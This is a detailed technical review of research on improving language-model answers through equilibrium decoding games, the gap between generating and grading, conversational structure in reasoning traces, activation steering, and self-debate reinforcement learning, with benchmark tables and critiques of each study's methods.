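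For free-text answers, the model must first sample the candidates. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-13B scored 33.1% with greedy decoding and 38.6% with equilibrium ranking, but the starting discriminator scored 39.1%. On GSM8K, Jacob and colleagues compared equilibrium ranking with a majority vote among the same 20 sampled solutions. With LLaMA-7B, the vote scored 14.7% and equilibrium ranking scored 15.1%. With LLaMA-13B, the scores were 22.5% and 23.0%. The differences between the two methods on GSM8K are no larger than the variation between runs.

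### Later equilibrium methods

Zhang and colleagues changed the Consensus Game's rules in their Bayesian Decoding Game. Players score when they rank the candidates in the same order, and each responds to the other's latest strategy instead of the average of its strategies over all rounds. In one case, the players reached agreement within about 100 rounds, while the Consensus Game was still fluctuating after many more. Accuracy improved less than speed, averaging 60.1% across LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on four benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for the Consensus Game and 50.6% for plain generation.

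Results on newer models are mixed. *From Self-Check to Consensus* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2025) reports that its game improved DeepSeek-7B's performance on MMLU by 12.4%. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from equilibrium ranking, the original method, when it was applied to three Qwen and DeepSeek models of about 7 billion parameters and the answer was chosen by majority vote. Equilibrium ranking scored 77.5% on ARC Challenge, compared with 77.0% when the models simply wrote their answers, and 59.7% on MMLU, compared with 60.0%. On GPQA the scores were 16.5% and 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the prompts or scoring may have had problems.

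*Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (Hagen, Müller and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Bayesian Decoding Game to questions about medical images. A model that writes free-text answers may divide its probability between "liver" and "hepatic region", and the players may never agree on which to rank first. The method therefore measures the remaining disagreement by how much probability would have to move between answers and how different those answers are in meaning. Moving probability between synonyms adds little to this measure, so the game can stop earlier. This reduced the number of rounds by about 20% without reducing accuracy.

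They tested five models on radiology and pathology questions, with another model judging the answers. These are the percentages judged correct:

| Model | Radiology: greedy | Radiology: top-rated candidate | Radiology: game | Pathology: greedy | Pathology: top-rated candidate | Pathology: game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.5 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.5 | 40.9 | 40.3 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
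| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 39.8 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The game scored an average of 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding, but its advantage shrank or disappeared with the largest model. Sampling up to eight candidates and choosing the one the model rated highest scored on average only 0.4 points less than the game. Hagen and colleagues did not test a majority vote among the candidates.

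All these tests used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The game is also harder to apply to reasoning models, because it needs a probability for each answer and these models' answers depend on long traces. Estimating those probabilities would take many samples, which could instead be used directly in a vote.

Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Nash Equilibrium Text*, use a different game, in which the players are the positions in a text. Each position scores higher when its token is more probable given all the others. The procedure changes one token at a time until no single change would make any position's token noticeably more probable. Given "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain", GPT-2 replaced Barcelona with Madrid, which made the whole sentence 1.26 times as probable. On three question-answering benchmarks, models of about 400 million parameters using this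 method matched the wording of reference answers better than ordinary models up to 18 times their size. All the models were told how long each answer should be. Jafari and colleagues point out that a more probable text isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Whether newer models still grade differently from how they write

Models still aren't equally good at writing answers and grading them, but which they do better depends on the task. Research from 2024 suggested that models were better at generating than understanding. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can give historically plausible responses, found that reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers when offered the right one.

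Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar advantage for grading when they asked GPT-5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, but when shown a score to grade, it accepted a right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores and one is right, these figures imply that the model would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in about 2%, both in about 10%, and neither in about 18%. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between answering and grading, but the gap was small for facts widely covered online.

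This advantage is useful only if the right answer is among the candidates, because a model grading its own samples can't choose an answer it never wrote.

Grading an argument can be harder than grading a fact. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models can be very bad at evaluating reasoning even when they are very good at producing it. They often worked out the correct answer themselves, then overlooked flaws in the reasoning they were checking or invented justifications for it. Such a model may approve a bad argument because its conclusion is right.

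### Agreement on a wrong answer

The Consensus Game can help when one player starts with a strong preference for the right answer and the other has a weaker preference for a wrong one. If both start by favouring Sydney as Australia's capital, nothing in the game moves them towards Canberra, and they only become more certain of the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the rewards can also work against accuracy, because a discriminator that recognises a wrong answer may score more by calling it correct.

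The Bayesian Decoding Game has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues prove that its basic version has n! equilibria for n candidates, one for every possible ranking, so with four candidates the players could agree on any of 24 rankings. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the players from the model's own probabilities and require them to treat "correct" and "incorrect" differently. But the players would still meet that requirement if they used Sydney to mean correct and Canberra to mean incorrect.

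A grader may also rate two incompatible answers equally. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts and then on updated versions of them. The models wrote the new answer but still rated both the old and new answers as correct. In the Consensus Game, rescaling would turn two equal ratings into 50% each, so the result would depend on which answer the generator was more likely to write.

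Chen and colleagues try to reward truthfulness by having three different models grade each answer. They count how often each pair of graders gives each combination of verdicts, and calculate the reward from the determinants of those tables. A grader that always says "correct" gets no reward, because its tables have a determinant of zero. The method scored 70.7% on MMLU, about eleven points more than equilibrium ranking. However, the proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that the graders' judgements are independent once the truth is known, which is doubtful for models trained on similar text and even more so for copies of one model.

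Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested another rule designed to reward honesty, which asks each voter to predict how the others will answer. When four language models judged 871 code-review items, every version of the rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Liu notes that the rule was designed for strategic voters, whereas language models are not strategic and share most of their training data.

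A model whose grading reliably matches its writing may not be more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten frontier models to write something that met a condition and then to judge whether it did. In one case, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with a list of attributes, then denied that it had all of them. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency on such tests with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. The pattern held between models but not between topics within a single model, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. It may be because some models tend to approve whatever they read, which would make them look consistent without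 helping them catch errors.

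## Arguments inside the traces of reasoning models

Role prompting asks a model for an internal debate, but reasoning models often write something similar without being asked. Their traces contain phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", followed by a correction or a new attempt. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that these traces simulate a conversation among several perspectives, and that this conversation helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate than other models.

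If they are right, models have learned to debate themselves simply because training rewarded correct answers. Alternatively, the models may just be checking their work in language that sounds like conversation. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the text would look very similar either way.

### Four conversational behaviours

Kim and colleagues looked for four behaviours in each trace:

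- In question-answering, the model asks a question and later answers it ("Why...? Because...").
- In a perspective shift, it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach ("Another possibility...").
- In a conflict of perspectives, it disagrees with or corrects another view ("No, actually...").
- In reconciliation, it combines conflicting views ("So perhaps both are true if...").

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each behaviour occurred. Its counts agreed closely with those of GPT-5.2, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with a human rater ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across behaviours.

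Kim and colleagues compared the traces of two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with those of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and instruction-following. Each reasoning model shares a base model with its instruction-tuned counterpart, which its developers trained to follow instructions rather than to write long traces. For this comparison, the prompt told all four models to write out their reasoning.

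Reasoning models write longer traces, which leaves more room for any behaviour to occur. Kim and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that adjusts for length and for the problem:

Y = β × (which model) + γ × log(trace length) + μ(problem) + error

Y is 1 if the behaviour occurs more than once in the trace and 0 otherwise, and μ covers everything that makes one problem different from another. The coefficient β is then the difference between two models in the share of traces with the behaviour, on the same problem and at the same length. These are the differences in percentage points:

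| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour closest to debate, and it is the only one with no statistically significant difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 after adjustment for trace length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more conflicts per trace (3.2 compared with 1.5), but its longer traces could account for that. The adjustment may also remove part of a real difference, because a model that argues with itself will write a longer trace as a result.

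Gemini also labels some ordinary checking as conflict. In one example, a small model tried four sums to reach a target of 14 and wrote after each that the result was wrong. Gemini counted four answered questions, four perspective shifts and four conflicts, although it attributed all four sums to the same voice.

### Conversation and accuracy

DeepSeek-R1 generally wrote more conversationally on harder problems. It averaged 6.0 conflicts per trace on one set of graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false logic expressions. These averages are not adjusted for trace length.

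Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues also estimated that more than 20% of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage came from social behaviours. These included the four conversational behaviours and others such as asking for information, disagreeing and agreeing.

However, conflict did not contribute to that advantage. With the other behaviours held constant, each additional conflict or perspective shift was associated with accuracy about 0.6 percentage points lower. Each answered question was associated with accuracy 0.9 points higher, and each positive expression, such as agreement or satisfaction, with accuracy 2 points higher. The reasoning models wrote about four more positive expressions per trace than the others, which corresponds to about eight points of accuracy. This is more than the seven points that Kim and colleagues attribute directly to all the social behaviours together.

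Models often write positive expressions after they have found the answer. One correct trace ends with "Yes, that's it!" and "Perfect!", which probably did not help solve the problem. The link between conflict and lower accuracy could have a similar explanation, since a model may reverse itself more often when it is stuck. Establishing cause and effect requires an experiment.

### How Gemini counted the voices

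Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini how many distinct perspectives each trace contained. For each perspective, Gemini filled in a short personality questionnaire and described the perspective's expertise. It then assigned every passage to one of the perspectives. Gemini found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace for an organic chemistry problem, including a planner, an expert who recalled similar reactions and a sceptical verifier. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's trace for the same problem. On average, it found about three perspectives in the reasoning models' traces and between one and two in the other models' traces.

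To test this method, Kim and colleagues used transcripts of 1,196 public debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and merged each transcript into a single block of text. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

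The test shows that Gemini can usually separate several people in a conversation. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would find only one voice in a transcript of one person thinking aloud. Gemini would likely make mistakes there, because its instructions list "but", "wait" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with corrections and moves from calculation to verification. It could therefore count one person who checks a sum and finds a mistake as two people.

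The personality scores have a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1's voices differed more in agreeableness and neuroticism than DeepSeek-V3's, and Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that R1's voices challenge one another. But the questionnaire includes items on finding fault with others and getting nervous easily, so a passage that corrects a mistake is likely to score low on agreeableness, and one that expresses doubt to score high on neuroticism. The sceptical verifier in the chemistry trace, for example, received the lowest possible score for agreeableness. The scores may therefore reflect the steps of solving a problem rather than differences in personality.

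### Steering with one feature

To test whether conversation improves accuracy, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal state while it was reasoning. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature represents from the passages in which it is active.

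Kim and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 features for a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. For each feature, a language model read about 50 passages in which the feature was active and judged how many were conversational. They kept the features that tended to be active at the start of a sentence and for which the model judged more than half the passages conversational.

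From these they chose feature 30939, which is active on words such as "Oh!". Gemini described it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment", and they chose it because research on human conversation links surprise to a change of perspective. About 66% of the passages in which it was active were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features.

Steering means adding the feature's pattern to the activations at every token:

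new activations = old activations + s × feature pattern

where s is the strength. A positive s amplifies the feature and a negative s suppresses it.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model scored 27.1% without steering, 54.8% with a steering strength of 10 and 23.8% with a strength of −10. Stronger steering in either direction lowered accuracy, so they left it out of their analysis.

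Steering also made the traces more conversational. Steering at a strength of 10 added about 2.2 answered questions, 1.2 perspective shifts, 1.1 conflicts and 0.4 reconciliations per trace, after adjusting for length. Steering at the negative strength reduced all four.

Kim and colleagues checked whether steering with any feature would have worked by trying 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 puzzles each. The conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points more than the others. That difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the 27.7-point gain from feature 30939, so most of that gain depends on something more specific than a link to conversation. The two groups also differed in that only the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences, where they might influence which step the model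 takes next.

Steering with feature 30939 also activated a wider range of features that Kim and colleagues classified as related to personality or expertise. This is weak evidence that the model was simulating a range of characters, because the categories were very broad. The personality features included one for words about gambling and casinos. Almost half the dictionary counted as expertise, including a feature for numbers and arithmetic, which would be more active whenever a model attempts more calculations.

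### Could surprise trigger checking without a debate?

Expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" or "Wait" could improve a model's accuracy by prompting it to check its work. In ordinary writing, they often come just before someone notices a mistake. A model that has learned this pattern may redo a calculation after writing one, even if it has no opposing view to consider.

The steering results are compatible with this explanation. At a steering strength of 10, the model checked its result against the target about 5.8 more times per trace, a larger increase than for any of the conversational behaviours, though it isn't adjusted for trace length. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and three other problem-solving habits account for about a fifth of the gain in accuracy, and they treat the rest as a direct effect of steering. But their analysis didn't separately estimate how much of the gain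 came from the conversational behaviours, so the direct effect is not evidence that debate caused the gain.

The steered model may also have made more attempts. In one puzzle, the model had to reach 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one paragraph and gave an answer that used numbers not in the puzzle. With steering, it tried many combinations before it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). More attempts help in Countdown because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. If every combination had a 5% chance of working, a model that tried six would solve the puzzle 26% of the time, and one that tried fifteen would solve it 54% of the time.

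The accuracy figures do not adjust for these extra attempts, and Kim and colleagues did not compare one steered trace with several ordinary ones. If the unsteered model had a 27.1% chance of solving each puzzle, at least one of three samples would be correct 61% of the time, and a program could find the correct one by checking the arithmetic. The true figure would be lower because some puzzles are much harder than others. Still, repeated sampling might match the steered model without any added conversation.

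There is also reason to doubt that features of this kind represent reasoning at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active in reasoning than in other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, they used a language model to write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and to paraphrase reasoning so that it no longer did. No feature passed all their tests.

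They suggest that sparse autoencoders favour simple cues because training penalises using many patterns at once. A word like "wait", which looks much the same each time, therefore incurs a smaller penalty than reasoning, which varies a lot. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 in one direction, and the rest of the reasoning has the same total squared strength spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. A penalty that takes 0.2 off every direction leaves the cue at 0.8 but keeps only about 1% of the squared strength of the rest.

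Models may still have internal representations of reasoning apart from these words. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested a sparse autoencoder that works on chunks of text instead of single tokens. The autoencoder detected 66% of passages in which a model backtracked, even with the verbal cues removed, compared with under 5% for two token-based methods. Feature 30939 comes from a token-based dictionary, so it may represent the word "Oh!" more than the change of mind that can follow.

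### Dialogue that appears during training

Kim and colleagues next tested whether training would produce conversational behaviour without rewarding it directly. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model with no instruction tuning, and used reinforcement learning to train it on Countdown for 250 steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

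Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Question-answering increased first, followed by perspective shifts and conflict, while reconciliation barely rose. Perspective shifts declined after about step 160, as the model began to find answers with fewer changes of approach.

At step 40, the model mechanically listed possible sums. In one of its traces from step 120, Gemini identified two voices, one that tried combinations and another that commented on the results with remarks such as "Again no luck". Kim and colleagues also point to the model's use of "we", although single authors often use it in mathematical writing. The model ended the trace by suggesting that the puzzle might be impossible.

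The result shows that the reward was enough to produce this kind of text, but not that the model was debating. Checks against the target increased more than any other problem-solving behavior Kim and colleagues measured. A model that tries a sum, rejects it and tries another will produce many of the phrases that count as questions, shifts and conflicts, but it will have little to reconcile because each failed sum is wrong.

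### Priming with dialogue or monologue

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues primed small models with worked examples before reinforcement learning. One group learned from dialogues in which two to four characters solved a problem together, and the other from solutions to the same problems by a single voice. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote both sets, and all the final answers were correct. Each set had 500 examples for training and 100 for validation. These are the approximate scores on Countdown during the reinforcement learning that followed:

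| Model | Training step | Dialogue first (%) | Monologue first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

For Qwen, the two groups later reached almost the same accuracy, and even the model with no priming eventually caught up, so dialogue mainly sped up learning. For Llama, the gap had widened by step 150, and the monologue group levelled off at around 18%.

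Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure caused the improvement, because the problems and answers were the same in both sets. But the examples differed in more than format. For the dialogues, the researchers asked the model for distinct characters, told it not to be too polite and mentioned that disagreement could help. For the monologues, they asked only for step-by-step reasoning.

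As a result, the dialogues could include mistakes and corrections that the monologues lacked. In one example, the solution requires pairs of numbers that multiply to 14 and share no common factor. In the dialogue, one character wrongly rules out 2 and 7, and another points out the mistake. In the monologue, the speaker accepts the pair immediately. In a Countdown example, the characters reach 20 instead of 32 and have to recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the solution and then verifies it.

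Training on the dialogues therefore gives a model examples of recovering from a failed attempt, which is especially useful in Countdown. A better control would be a monologue in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes. If models learned equally quickly from that, the corrections, rather than the extra characters, would explain the benefit.

In the Llama experiment, Kim and colleagues combined all the characters' reasoning into a single block to keep the examples similar in length. Dialogue had a larger advantage there than with Qwen, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on giving each character a separate block. However, the Llama and Qwen results may differ for other reasons.

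The benefit also carried over to judging whether political claims were true, using fact-checks from the website PolitiFact. Models that had learned from Countdown dialogues improved faster at this task than models with no priming. The experiment didn't test models primed with monologues, which might have helped just as much.

The later conference abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* makes a narrower claim about training than the January abstract. It reports faster improvement than in base models but omits the comparison with monologue, perhaps only for brevity.

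### Following eight personas through a trace

Counting voices in the text can't show whether anything similar happens inside the model. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for personas in the activations instead. They defined eight, based on a theory of how people solve maths problems:

- The interpreter reads and restates the problem.
- The analyst identifies its structure.
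- The planner outlines an approach.
- The solver carries it out.
- The explorer tries alternatives.
- The verifier checks results.
- The monitor keeps track of progress and confusion.
- The arbiter commits to an answer.

For each persona, they prompted the model both to adopt the behaviour ("Respond like a strategic planner") and to avoid it ("Do not plan or outline"). Subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first gave a direction for that persona. They then measured how strongly the activations at each token pointed in that direction:

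alignment = (persona direction · activations) / length of persona direction

They call the eight changing alignments a polylogue. On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start of a trace, the explorer and solver were active in the middle, and the arbiter was strongest at the end.

The eight persona directions overlapped considerably. Their effective rank, which would have been 8 if they were all independent and equally important, ranged from 1.9 to 3.7 across the four models tested. The solver and verifier directions were particularly similar, though these two roles would have to differ most in a debate between a proposer and a critic.

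Herrmann and colleagues then checked whether the activations matched the text. Another language model labelled each paragraph with the persona it expressed, and the researchers ranked the eight personas by how closely the paragraph's activations aligned with each one. A paragraph scored 1 if its label came first in the ranking, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Random rankings would score 0.34 on average. A simple baseline used the same ranking for every paragraph, with the most common label first.

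They also tried steering. For each model, they identified the personas and parts of the trace that best predicted a correct answer, then strengthened or weakened those personas at the corresponding points. This table shows how well each ranking matched the text, and the effect of steering on 504 questions from MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Match using label frequency | Match using activations | Accuracy before steering (%) | Accuracy after steering (%) |
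|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4 | 48.8 |

The activations matched the text better than label frequency did in only two of the four models, and the difference was small in both. A single paragraph can contain exploration, calculation and checking, so giving it one label may understate the match.

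Alignments with the personas helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than alignments with random directions did, so their predictive power can't be attributed to the personas. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a monitor still active at the end of the trace. This fits the link Kim and colleagues found between conflict and lower accuracy, and it may likewise reflect a model that hasn't resolved its difficulties.

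Steering raised accuracy in three models by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points in Phi-4-reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues did not test the gains for statistical significance and advise caution about the smaller ones. They also chose the steering layer and strength using a different set of personas, which may have contributed to the drop in Phi-4-reasoning.

### Whether the voices are real

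The evidence leaves at least three possibilities open. Models may have learned that certain phrases lead to useful next steps, and these phrases happen to resemble conversation. They may work through competing hypotheses that read like a dialogue when written down. Or they may represent several distinct reasoners internally and switch between them.

The last possibility has the least support. To establish it, researchers would need to show that passages attributed to one voice share an internal state that differs from those of the other voices, and that this state affects the answer. Kim and colleagues had Gemini identify voices from the text, which cannot show this. They take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Herrmann and colleagues say that their term "polylogue" does not imply separate agents or voices.

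The style can still affect the result. The trace is part of the computation as well as a report on it, in the sense that each token a model writes becomes input for later tokens, so a "Wait" can change what comes next.

A reasoning trace isn't a complete record of what the model computes. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the direction for the explorer stayed active even though the model wrote almost nothing that counted as exploration. The model could have been exploring without writing it down, or the direction may not represent exploration precisely. In the debates that Batra and colleagues studied, copies often switched to a new answer before writing any reasoning for it. A trace can therefore contain an objection that had no effect on the answer, or leave out the reason the answer changed.

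Even if the voices in a trace were distinct, they wouldn't be independent, because everything the model has already written, including its mistakes, influences each new passage. Agreement among three voices at the end of one trace is therefore weaker evidence for an answer than agreement among three separate traces.

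## Training a model on its own disagreements

The models in most debate experiments were not trained to debate. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, a program checks each answer against a known solution, and the model learns to solve problems alone, without ever having to read two conflicting solutions and work out which is right. Discussion among identical copies can beat a plain vote only if the copies give right answers more weight than wrong ones, which they are unlikely to do without that skill.

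Several recent methods try to train this skill using disagreements among a model's own answers. They score how each argument turns out, whereas priming a model with example dialogues only shows it what an argument looks like. Most check the result against a known solution, but one treats the majority answer as correct.

### From eight answers to a second attempt

*Learning from Self-Debate* introduces Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which adds a second attempt to ordinary training:

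1. The model writes eight separate answers to a maths problem. A program gives each a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
2. The program picks two of the eight. Random pairing takes any two. Frequency pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads both. The prompt presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. It asks the model to list the conflicts, explain any errors, and then either switch or defend its answer.
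4. The model writes four or eight new answers, and the program scores them in the same way.
5. The program updates the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely in both attempts.

Take the gift-bag problem, where the right answer is $24 and allowing for the absent guests twice gives $18. Suppose four of the eight answers are $18, three are $24 and one is $32, so a plain vote would choose $18. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

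advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97. Each $24 answer therefore has an advantage of 1.29 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77 and becomes less likely.

Frequency pairing then shows the model an $18 solution and a $24 solution in random order. The most common answer is usually right, so if it always appeared in the same position, the model could learn to pick that position. Suppose six of the eight new answers are $24 and two are still $18. The average reward is now 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore pushes hardest against answering $18 after reading the correct working.

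If all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In the second attempt, this happened more often as the model learned to settle the disagreements, so most of the debate training took place early.

### Why extra rounds add less and less

The method comes with a theorem that extends the counting model of debate, in which a copy adds one to its count for every answer it reads. *Learning from Self-Debate* adds a second set of counts for the copy's private critique of the arguments.

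Let p be the copy's belief in the right answer and S its total count. The critique adds m counts each round, and on average b of them go to the right answer. The critique's advantage is

δ = b − m × p

This is positive when the critique favours the right answer more than the copy's present belief does. If the copy reads n answers and gives each a weight of w, its expected belief after the round is

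E[new p] = p + δ / (S + m + w × n)

Like the martingale theorem, this theorem assumes that the copies a given copy reads have the same average belief as that copy. When δ is zero, the theorem reduces to the martingale result, and the expected belief does not change.

Suppose a copy has counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief is 0.6. It reads five answers, each with a weight of 1. Its critique then adds two counts, of which 80% go to the right answer. Then δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises to 0.6 + 0.4/12, or about 0.633.

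The same critique does less in the next round because the copy's total count has grown from 5 to 12. If δ stayed at 0.4, the first three rounds would add 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Five rounds would add 9.2 points altogether, and ten would add 12.6. In general, if δ is at least μ in each of T rounds, and C stands for m + w × n, then

total gain ≥ (μ / C) × log[ (S + (T + 1) × C) / (S + C) ]

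This guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Even that is optimistic for long debates, because the critique's advantage cannot stay constant. A critique that always puts 80% of its counts on the right answer has no advantage over a belief that has already reached 80%. As the copies read the same text, their mistakes also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Together, these effects would make debate performance peak after a few rounds and then decline, a pattern the researchers saw on three of their four benchmarks.

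The theorem describes what a useful critique would do but does not show that training produces one. To check, the researchers counted how often copies of Qwen3-4B-Base changed their answers after one round of debate. With ordinary training, 5.3% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. With self-debate training, the figures were 9.4% and 2.2%. The written criticism improved less. Its average correctness, graded by another model on a scale from 0 to 3, rose only from 0.78 to 0.88. The model apparently became better at choosing between answers but not much better at explaining what was wrong with them.

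### Results on competition maths

The researchers trained three small models with and without the debate step and tested them on four sets of competition problems. Five copies answered each problem and then revised once. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base with frequency pairing:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training, vote (%) | Ordinary training, debate (%) | Self-debate training, vote (%) | Self-debate training, debate (%) |
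|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| Average | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Training raised average accuracy after debate from 53.6% to 61.6%. Debate went from 0.6 points worse than a vote on the first answers to 4.9 points better. The model also improved working alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%. Random pairing did almost as well, reaching 60.0% after debate. Accuracy after debate rose less for the smaller models, from 52.9% to 57.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 33.6% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-3B.

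Self-debate training uses more computation per step, which could explain some of the improvement. The researchers therefore stopped one run of Qwen3-4B-Base after 125 steps, when it had used less computation than 200 steps of ordinary training. It still scored 55.8% after debate, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary model. A vote on its first answers scored one point lower than the ordinary model's, so the benefit in this run came entirely from revising those answers.

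On MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, debate beat the vote by only 0.2 points for the 8B model and 0.3 for the 3B model. For the 4B model, debate did 1.1 points worse than the vote, compared with 3.8 points worse after ordinary training. In one problem, the model had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One copy went on to give the coefficient of k, which was not part of the problem, and more copies adopted that wrong answer during the debate.

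The researchers suspect that long wrong answers dominate the text the copies share. In their MATH500 case study, wrong first answers averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. But models also write more on problems that are hard for them, so length may be a result of the difficulty rather than the reason the other copies change their answers.

### How much of the gain needs a debate

A debate among five copies with one revision produces ten answers, while the vote in the table counts five. The researchers also report votes with 4 samples per problem on MATH500 and 32 on the other sets. Self-debate training raised the 8B model's average in these votes from 58.0% to 65.0%, a gain of seven points without any discussion, compared with eight points when the copies debated. These votes used fewer answers than the debates on MATH500 and more on the other sets, so the results don't show which method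 is better with the same number of answers. They do show that training on disagreements can be worthwhile even for someone who only plans to vote.

The size of debate's lead is also uncertain. On AMC 2023, the trained 8B model scored 80.6% alone and 93.6% with a vote among 32 samples, but only 80.0% with a vote among five. If 32 votes help that much, five should help noticeably. The debates and the single-model tests used different programs and prompts, which may have lowered the score for the vote among five and made debate look better. The benchmarks are also small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem changes a single run's score by 3.3 percentage points.

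The benefit of debating mostly disappeared outside maths. On four tests of everyday knowledge, medicine and preferences between texts, the model trained with frequency pairing averaged 73.6% by vote and 73.8% after debate. The model with ordinary training averaged 71.9% and 70.7%. When copies of either model wrote news summaries, the summaries overlapped less with a reference summary after each round of debate.

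Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train separate versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model as generators, which answer first, and critics, which read those answers and write new ones. They set a critic's advantage as

advantage = 2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the generators' average accuracy) + a length bonus

Excluding the length bonus, a correct critic has an advantage of 2 when every generator was wrong and zero when every generator was right. Three generators and three critics averaged 41.9% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.9% when the original model played every part.

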